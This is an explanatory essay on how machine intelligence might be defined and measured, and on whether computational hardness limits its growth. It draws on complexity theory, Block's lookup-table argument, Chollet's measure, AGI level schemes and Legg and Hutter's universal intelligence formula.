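# What Intelligence Means for a Machine, and Whether It Can Grow Without Limit

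## The two questions and the terms they need

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or planning a delivery route. It raises two questions that are hard to separate. The first is what people measure when they call a machine intelligent, or more intelligent than another. The second is whether that quantity can keep growing, perhaps by a constant factor every year, or whether the difficulty of the problems limits it. Much of the argument concerns two levels of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as able as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system far better than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all of those tasks.

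Some of the people who build these systems expect machine ability to keep multiplying. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used for it, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. It estimates that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows roughly tenfold a year, but leaves open how much that growth increases ability.

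The reply starts from the problems rather than the machines. Keith Adams argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that many natural tasks are hard in a precise mathematical sense, and that this hardness would limit a superintelligence much as it limits people. Genewein and colleagues also write that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Both sides therefore accept that there are limits, but they disagree about whether those limits lie close enough to human ability to make much difference.

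### Two meanings of "exponential"

Both camps rely on the word "exponential", and they use it for different things.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. If a computer's speed doubles every year, it is 1,024 times as fast after ten years and about a million times as fast after twenty.

Exponential cost describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, not how it changes over time. For example, a traveller has a pile of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable selection that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each item either goes in or stays out, so one item gives two possible selections, two give four, ten give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. Each added item doubles the work for a program that tries every selection.

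Suppose a computer's speed doubles every year and it runs the try-everything program for one hour. Each year it can handle exactly one more item than the year before. If its speed instead grew tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, it could handle a little over three more items each year. In both cases the machine improves exponentially, but the largest pile it can handle grows linearly. This arithmetic applies to one crude program, and a better program for the same job could give a completely different result. Computational complexity theory studies when better programs exist.

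### What it costs to solve a problem

An algorithm is a precise list of instructions that a machine can follow. In complexity theory, a "problem" is a general question with blanks in it, such as "what is the shortest round trip through these towns?", and an instance is that question with the blanks filled in by a particular list of towns. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes one enormous instance, a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Finding the shortest tour and proving that it was the shortest took the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. This solved that one instance but brought the general problem no closer to a solution.

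Input size is the length of the instance when written down. A short numeral can stand for a huge quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary numeral of 60 digits already exceeds the age of the universe in seconds. Suppose a program looks for a factor of a number by dividing it by every smaller number in turn. The count of divisions is proportional to the number itself, so it doubles with each extra binary digit. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers also uses only division, but it needs at most five division steps for each decimal digit of the smaller one. It is therefore fast even for numbers hundreds of digits long, for which the first method would be hopelessly slow.

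Instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Complexity theorists usually report the worst case, which is the number of steps an algorithm takes on the hardest instance of each size n. An algorithm with a bad worst case can therefore still be fast on most instances that arise in practice.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes in the worst case grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the usual school method takes about n² steps. An algorithm runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows by a constant factor each time n goes up by one, as with 2ⁿ.

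| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 (a millionth of a second) | 1,024 (a millionth of a second) |
| 50 | 125,000 (about a ten-thousandth of a second) | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (13 days) |
| 100 | 1,000,000 (a thousandth of a second) | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |

At n = 10 there is nothing to choose between them, and at n = 9 the cubic algorithm is actually the slower one.

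Some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. A running time of 2 to the power √n, for example, eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows more slowly than 2ⁿ. Running times that grow more slowly than every exponential are called subexponential, though Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that complexity theorists often use "exponential" for some of these in-between rates as well.

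Computer scientists draw the line at polynomials partly because a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. Moving from one ordinary computer design to another also typically does no worse than square or cube the number of steps, which leaves it polynomial. But the line is only a rough guide to what is practical. Stephen Cook, in a chapter of *The Millennium Prize Problems*, edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, gives the example of a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impossible to run even at n = 10. Aaronson gives the opposite example of 1.00000001ⁿ, which is exponential but still barely above 1 when n is a million. Such cases are rare among the algorithms people use, which is why "polynomial" is still equated with "feasible".

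### Satisfiability, P and NP

One problem does more work in this subject than any other. Satisfiability, or SAT for short, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. In the version named 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses. Each clause offers three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and every clause must come out true at once. Here is an instance with three variables and three clauses:

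(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

Three variables allow eight settings, and each clause here rules out exactly one. The first clause fails when all three variables are false, the second when A and B are true and C is false, and the third when A and C are true and B is false. The other five settings, including the one with every variable true, satisfy all three clauses, so the answer for this instance is yes. For the answer to be no, a three-variable formula with clauses like these would need all eight possible clauses.

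With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so the time needed to try them all grows as shown in the right-hand column of the table. Better methods exist. Cook put the best bound then proved for 3-SAT at about 1.5ⁿ, which for 100 variables means about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, or thirteen years instead of 40 trillion. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published 3-SAT algorithms that run in subexponential time. Showing that a problem requires exponential time takes a proof that no faster method can exist, because one method's running time doesn't rule out a better method.

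A huge number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard either. The number of possible routes between two towns can double with every junction on the map, but well-known algorithms find the shortest in polynomial time while examining only a small fraction of them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) lists finding shortest paths among the efficiently solvable problems, but finding longest paths among those with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

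Complexity theorists sort problems into complexity classes, sets of problems that an algorithm can solve within a stated limit on time, memory or some other resource. The best-known classes contain only yes-or-no problems, but a program that solves a yes-or-no problem can often be used to find an actual solution too. Suppose a program could tell whether any SAT formula is satisfiable. To find a setting that works, somebody could fix A as true, ask whether the formula is still satisfiable, switch A to false if the answer is no, and then do the same for B and each remaining variable. A formula with a hundred variables would take about a hundred questions.

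P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT the certificate is a setting of the variables, and checking it takes one pass through the clauses. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that can follow many branches of a computation at once. Aaronson corrects the common mistake of reading it as "non-polynomial".

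The definition covers only "yes" answers, and the Swedish tour shows how much harder a "no" can be to establish. Keld Helsgaun found a route of length 855,597 on 18 March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances and confirm that a tour of that length exists. Proving that no tour was shorter than his took until 20 May 2004.

Reductions connect the problems in NP. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. The translation to SAT creates three variables for each exam, meaning "this exam is in slot 1", "in slot 2" and "in slot 3", and one clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each pair of exams that share a student, it adds three clauses forbidding the pair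 to occupy the same slot. (If a solution marks one exam for two slots, the school can pick either.) Fifty exams with 200 clashing pairs become a formula with 150 variables and 650 clauses, which is satisfiable exactly when a timetable exists. Any fast method for SAT therefore gives a fast method for timetabling. This translation shows that SAT is at least as hard as the timetable problem, but by itself it doesn't show whether the timetable problem is as hard as SAT.

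A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, proved that SAT is NP-complete. The proof uses the fact that every problem in NP has a checking program. A formula can describe that program's run step by step, with variables standing for the unknown certificate, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when there is a certificate that the checker would accept. Showing that another problem is NP-hard then takes only a reduction to it from SAT or from any other problem already known to be NP-hard. Researchers have since proved many hundreds of other problems NP-complete, including 3-SAT, the yes-or-no forms of the packing problem and the round-trip problem ("is there a tour within this budget?"), and the exam timetable problem.

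A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, so P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Adams describes NP-complete problems more loosely, as problems whose answers are easy to check but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. That description is too broad, because it also fits factoring whole numbers, and Cook thinks the yes-or-no version of factoring is probably not NP-complete.

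Two larger classes matter for games and long plans. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. It includes the problem of deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP contains the one before it.

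### Agents and environments

The problems so far have all been stated in full at the start. People, animals and machines mostly have to act before they know the whole problem, and learn about it by acting. The standard description of this situation has an agent and an environment that take turns. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether a person, a program or a group. The environment is everything the agent deals with; it receives the actions and returns observations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add a reward, a number the agent receives that measures how good its present situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives the next action.

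Their small example is a game with two coins. In each round, the player guesses whether a toss of both coins will show zero, one or two heads, and earns a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess "one", which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" wins 64% of rounds and "one" only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias and switches doubles its average winnings. Switching is better once the chance of heads exceeds two thirds. Ten rounds allow 59,049 sequences of guesses, but a sensible player doesn't need to go through them.

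The framework puts no conditions on what happens inside the agent or the environment, so almost any game or test fits into it, as does any problem from complexity theory. For example, an environment could show the agent a new 3-SAT formula each morning and pay a dollar for every satisfying assignment it returns by evening. The agent's income would depend on how quickly it could solve instances of this NP-complete problem and on which instances the environment sent.

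## What counts as intelligence in a machine

An agent that earns a dollar for each formula it solves has a measurable income, but it takes a further decision to treat that income as a measure of intelligence. Researchers have made that decision in very different ways. Some look only at how a machine behaves. Others also care how it came by its abilities, or how long it needs to use them. Four machines help to show how much depends on the choice:

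- A giant lookup table holds a prepared reply for every conversation that anyone could type in an hour.
- A chess engine, such as IBM's Deep Blue, plays chess at the highest level and does nothing else. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.
- A language model with fixed weights is a text-trained program whose internal numbers (the weights) stay the same once people start using it. It can work with anything in the current conversation but keeps none of it afterwards.
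- A perfect slow learner draws every correct lesson from the least possible evidence, but takes a billion years over each answer.

### Turing's test and the lookup table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, for a fixed time. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

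Deep Blue fails this test because it can't converse, and the slow learner fails because the hour ends before its first reply. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says that modern language models pass some versions of the test. It treats this as evidence against the test, arguing that the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

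People are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so any sentence containing "father" drew a stock question about the user's father. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* tells this story, then fixes the Turing test by removing the judge. The revised test defines intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any typed remarks. Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

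Block's machine is a lookup table. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, so a huge team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin A, B, C, continuing until the hour is up. If the machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. Block concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether a thing is intelligent, because it also matters how the behaviour is produced.

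The table would be absurdly large. Block estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour allows about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each possible remark by the judge, so only the judge's choices multiply the number of entries. On his figures, one remark from the judge requires 10¹⁵ stored replies. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. Two remarks require 10³⁰ replies. Six remarks, or about three minutes of typing, require 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

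Another way of counting gives a similar answer. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, allowing for its predictability, so someone who talks at 200 words a minute produces about 1,000 bits a minute. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that any observable process could involve at most about 10¹²², or 2⁴⁰⁵, bits. The possible questions therefore outnumber the available bits after about 80 words, or 24 seconds of speech at that rate. By contrast, Alexander Pruss (2024) recalls that Turing thought 10⁹ bits of memory would be enough to do well in the game.

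Block anticipated the objection that the machine would be too large to build. He replied that he was attacking a definition, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. He added that the machine might also be physically possible, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible and so able to store any amount of information in a small space.

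The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted much of this and still defended the test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) borrows the idea of an interactive proof from complexity theory. A questioner asks unpredictable questions of a source that may be cheating, and each right answer makes cheating less likely but never logically impossible. Passing a Turing test likewise doesn't logically prove that the machine is more than a table, but if tables can't exceed a certain size, passing a long enough test makes it overwhelmingly likely. Shieber originally estimated that the longest test a table could pass would last less than a minute. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) lowered that estimate by including the time signals need to travel within such a large store.

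Block also considered adding efficiency to the definition, so that a machine is intelligent if it responds sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He pointed out that adding this requirement means accepting his main claim, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also saw that a table might qualify if the machine only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, while people might not qualify if it has to be avoided altogether, since nobody knows whether human thought avoids it.

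Shieber's numbers weaken the first half of that dilemma, because a pure table can't postpone the growth beyond the first minute of a conversation, and people can talk for hours. They don't rule out Block's hybrid, which combines a small set of stored trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. They also don't rule out his other example, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and moves a robot accordingly. The resources it needs don't have to grow explosively with the length of the conversation, and Block still denies that it is intelligent. Many people would disagree with him, and counting resources won't settle the dispute.

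Aaronson finds the efficiency reply extremely interesting, because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential relevant to what has a mind, but he declines to endorse it. He draws a more modest conclusion from the table. A finite table could pass any test of fixed length, so no theorem about what computers can't compute will show that a machine must fail. Anyone who thinks machines must fail has to argue that passing would take too many computational resources. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that in 2011, and language models, which are tiny compared with any such table, have since made it harder to believe.

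### Breadth, level and the human profile

Morris and colleagues keep Turing's focus on behaviour but ask for much more of it. Their rule is "capabilities, not processes", and they rate a system by its performance and by its generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
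| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

A system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate people. A narrow system handles one clearly defined set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most tasks. Deep Blue is a Level 4 narrow system. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Level 1 of the general scale, and they suggest that most people use "AGI" to mean Level 2.

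Under a definition that ignores processes, the lookup table rates very highly, even on learning. Suppose an examiner invents a card game, explains the rules and plays a few hands. The team that wrote the table also wrote sensible replies for that conversation, including early mistakes and later improvement, so the table appears to learn. For the hour it covers, it rates as highly as the team that wrote it. A fixed-weight language model can qualify too if it picks up new tasks from instructions and examples. The slow learner's rating depends on whether the tasks have deadlines, because the levels don't include any.

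Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that a system is rarely just narrow or just general, and they use five degrees of breadth instead. The larger practical problem is that a percentile across "most cognitive tasks" needs an agreed list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues say does not exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still finds that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Definitions of AGI also differ widely in how much ability they require. One of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves the term for a system that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to Level 5.

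Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their list from psychology. For them a system counts as AGI if it is at least the equal of a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. They break this down with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It gives ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

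| Domain (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

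Both models are old by now, but their zeros for memory storage point to a wider problem. Memory storage means learning something new and retaining it, which a model with fixed weights can't do unless engineers attach an external memory. Without one, its score can't exceed 90%. The slow learner would also score just under 90%, because it would lose every point for speed and a few elsewhere, such as for long pauses in conversation. So a machine that never retains anything new could score almost the same as one that learns perfectly but takes aeons.

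That happens because the ten scores are added together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies the method of averaging, on the grounds that a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person as a whole. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's score would then drop from 57% to 0%. Neither method is obviously right, which is a good reason to look at the ten separate scores before the total.

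Deep Blue would score close to zero, because chess isn't on the list. A lookup table that handles only typed text would lose the marks for sight and hearing. But Block argued that a lookup table could also control a robot with a full set of senses, provided that each sense delivers only finitely many distinguishable signals in a given time. Such a table could score 100%.

### Skill gained per unit of experience

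François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks all such tests measure the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can make a system skilled at any known task without making it intelligent, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of it being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

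For Chollet, intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where "its" refers to the system, and the measure takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the task departs from that experience. Leaving out some notation, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × expected value of ( generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

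The scope is the set of tasks that count, and "value" is how much whoever sets up the measure cares about each task. "Skill" is the level the learner has to reach. The expected value is an average over the courses of training the learner might go through, and courses in which it never reaches that level add nothing.

The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If the shortest program that does the task well enough is 1,000 bits long, priors are the fraction of those bits that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, added up step by step and divided by the same 1,000 bits. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that would be perfect in training. If the training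 cases already reveal the whole solution, the difficulty is zero.

Suppose a learner starts with 100 relevant bits, takes in 300 more, and faces a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.25. A learner that starts with the same 100 bits but needs 900 bits of experience to reach the same skill gets 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. Researchers can only approximate these numbers for real systems, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every object.

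The lookup table's score now drops from the maximum to zero, because it starts with the entire solution and the numerator counts only generalisation. Deep Blue scores almost zero for the same reason. Chollet also describes a table that does learn, by storing every situation it meets and, in a new one, reusing the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would still barely generalise.

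The slow learner gets the highest score. The formula has no term for time or computing power. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as things others might want to add, but he leaves them out because he thinks research most needs to improve how efficiently information is used.

Language models are hard to classify. In Chollet's scheme, a training procedure can be intelligent, while the trained network it produces is a fixed "skill program". Genewein and colleagues draw a similar line when they say that a theoretical learning algorithm should be compared with a model's training algorithm and not with the finished model. But a model that works out an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples in the conversation has learned something by any ordinary standard, even though its weights haven't changed. If the text of the conversation counts as part of the system's changing state, the model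 is a learner. The mathematics works whether or not that text is included, but the same computer gets a very different score in each case.

#### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge needed is what he believes people are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Neither the solver nor its developers should have seen the test puzzles in advance.

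The test has since gone through several versions. The best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%, but that score is no guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with small interactive environments that the player has to explore. It counts the moves a player needs to solve an environment the first time they see it. To win, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires efficiency that matches or exceeds human level, averaged over environments that its makers keep private.

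These scores bear on some parts of Chollet's position more than others. A high score can't refute his definition, because the definition concerns what a system used to reach that score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, so accuracy alone misses what Chollet wants to measure. However, because no score could count against the definition, it isn't a prediction.

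In his 2019 paper, he wrote that the evidence suggested deep-learning models were much like the nearest-match table, able to reach any level of skill but only with dense coverage of the cases they would face. He allowed that later methods might do better, and they have. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody had such a proof to put in the training data, so looking up the nearest stored answer can't explain it. The definition still holds, but the comparison with a table no longer describes the best systems.

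A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that it is. He says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, includes limits in his definition that Chollet leaves out. For him, a system is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings even though it works with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and speed. It can receive tasks at any moment, the tasks have deadlines, and some concern things it knows nothing about.

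Wang defines intelligence as adapting with limited knowledge and time, which is how most hard problems have to be solved. A school, for example, has to publish an exam timetable by Friday even though it can't check every possible one. A machine with unlimited time wouldn't need intelligence in this sense, so the slow learner, which comes top on Chollet's measure, isn't intelligent at all on Wang's. The lookup table isn't either, because it covers every case in its small world and never adapts. Deep Blue does run short of time, since it can't search every line of play, but it doesn't learn from its games. A fixed-weight language model adapts within a conversation, so it meets the definition only until the conversation ends.

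Wang's definition separates adaptive systems from other systems, but it provides no scale for judging which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent. This is a weakness because determining whether intelligence is growing exponentially requires measuring it as a quantity.

### Better than a research field

Genewein and colleagues are mainly interested in machine intelligence above human level. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is Morris and colleagues' Level 2. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, and their remaining weak spots hold down their rating.

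Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do so in virtually every area of human interest, and in a year or less. The experts' work would amount to at least 100,000 person-years. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could begin by building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. They dropped it partly because people who use AI well might keep adding something for a very long time.

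A system that works at expert level in every field but never above it falls between Genewein and colleagues' two definitions. This matters for reading forecasts, because a company could transform whole industries with a million copies of such a system without having a superintelligence by this standard. But if the copies together outperformed the experts, they would count as one, since Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

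The slow learner doesn't meet this standard because it takes too long, and Deep Blue doesn't because it only plays chess. A table of answers written by people contains only what those people could find, so it might be faster than they were but couldn't solve problems they couldn't. A language model with fixed weights can meet the standard if it beats the experts, even though it will have forgotten the work by the next day.

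### Where the verdicts part

| Criterion | Lookup table | Chess engine | Fixed language model | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person (Turing) | passes | fails | passes some versions | fails |
| Level and breadth | as high as its authors | high but narrow | depends on results | depends on deadlines |
| Human ability profile | up to 100% with all senses | near zero | at most 90% without added memory | just under 90% |
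| Skill per unit of experience | zero | near zero | disputed | highest possible |
| Adapting with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | fails | fails | only within a conversation | fails |
| Beating large groups of experts | fails | fails | possible | fails |

People disagree most about the table, which has knowledge but doesn't learn, and the slow learner. Most people would hesitate to call either one intelligent, which suggests that the everyday idea of intelligence includes both learning and speed, though nobody has settled how much each one counts.

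How we define intelligence also affects whether it can grow without limit. If engineers make a computer ten times as fast and change nothing else, its intelligence by Chollet's measure does not change, because it learns no more from each example than before. The machine may be much closer to superintelligence by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, because it now finishes in a year what used to take ten. People who disagree about whether faster chips make machines more intelligent may therefore agree on every fact about the machines.

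### Whether "intelligence" is a technical term

Keith Adams thinks these disagreements show that serious arguments shouldn't depend on the word "intelligence". In an opinion piece on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed, he writes that no solid concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for it. In his view, the abbreviations AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) only make an intuition sound technical. He adds that what counts as intelligence keeps changing, because people stop calling an ability intelligent once they understand how it works. Compilers and heuristic search, for example, were once considered AI. He would rather argue from hardness, which has an exact definition.

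Adams is right about ordinary usage, and that much of the debate about superintelligence slides between meanings. But formal concepts of intelligence do exist. One is Chollet's, and another, which supports theorems, is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists have had a working definition of general intelligence for a century, and that AI researchers make surprisingly little use of it. They define it as the common factor behind people's scores on many different mental tests. None of these concepts captures everything the word means, and the formal ones are impossible to compute exactly, so Adams could fairly reply that there is no single agreed concept, though that is a weaker claim than the one he makes.

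Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which has no single definition either. A sprinter and a marathon runner can argue about which of them is fitter. Trainers still measure fitness with batteries of tests whose results tend to go together, and the results are good enough to show that one person is fitter than another. They can also measure how quickly somebody improves. A score on a fixed test, such as GPT-5's 57% on the 2025 profile, doesn't change when people's opinions of the model do.

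Computational hardness is a property of problems, so it cannot be used to rank machines by how well they handle particular instances either. Chess generalised to an n-by-n board is one of the hardest problems in the class EXP, but nobody could have predicted from that whether Deep Blue would beat Kasparov on the ordinary board.

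## A mathematical measure of intelligence and its upper limit

A ranking of machines has to be based on how they perform, and Legg and Hutter proposed a way to express any agent's performance as a single number. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* condenses definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg told Cyril Fievet, for *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (2005), that human intelligence is a specific case of this broader concept.

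### From one sentence to a formula

The first step is to score an agent in a single environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900, so which one did better depends on how many rounds are counted. A common remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but at 5% an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment might offer 1/2 for success in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so that the environment itself gives more reward for early success. The agent's score V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent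 π collects on average in environment μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

They include every such environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight in an average, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the weight. A long string can still have low complexity. A string of a trillion zeros does, because a short loop prints it, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

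These weights add up to at most 1. No program is the beginning of another, so a series of random bits made by tossing a coin can start with at most one program. The chance that it starts with a particular program of K bits is 2^−K, and because no two programs can both come up, their chances can't total more than 1.

The agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over all the environments:

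Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

A toy version with three environments and two agents shows how it works. The numbers are invented.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two levers pay alternately | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A board game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, both agents would average 0.4. With Legg and Hutter's weights, the specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.038, and the generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.213. An agent that earned every possible reward would score 0.376.

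Real board games would count for much less. If the shortest program for the rules of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to a score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action worked after each observation and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. An agent that looks ahead scores higher still. In one example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident.

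### Why simple environments count for more

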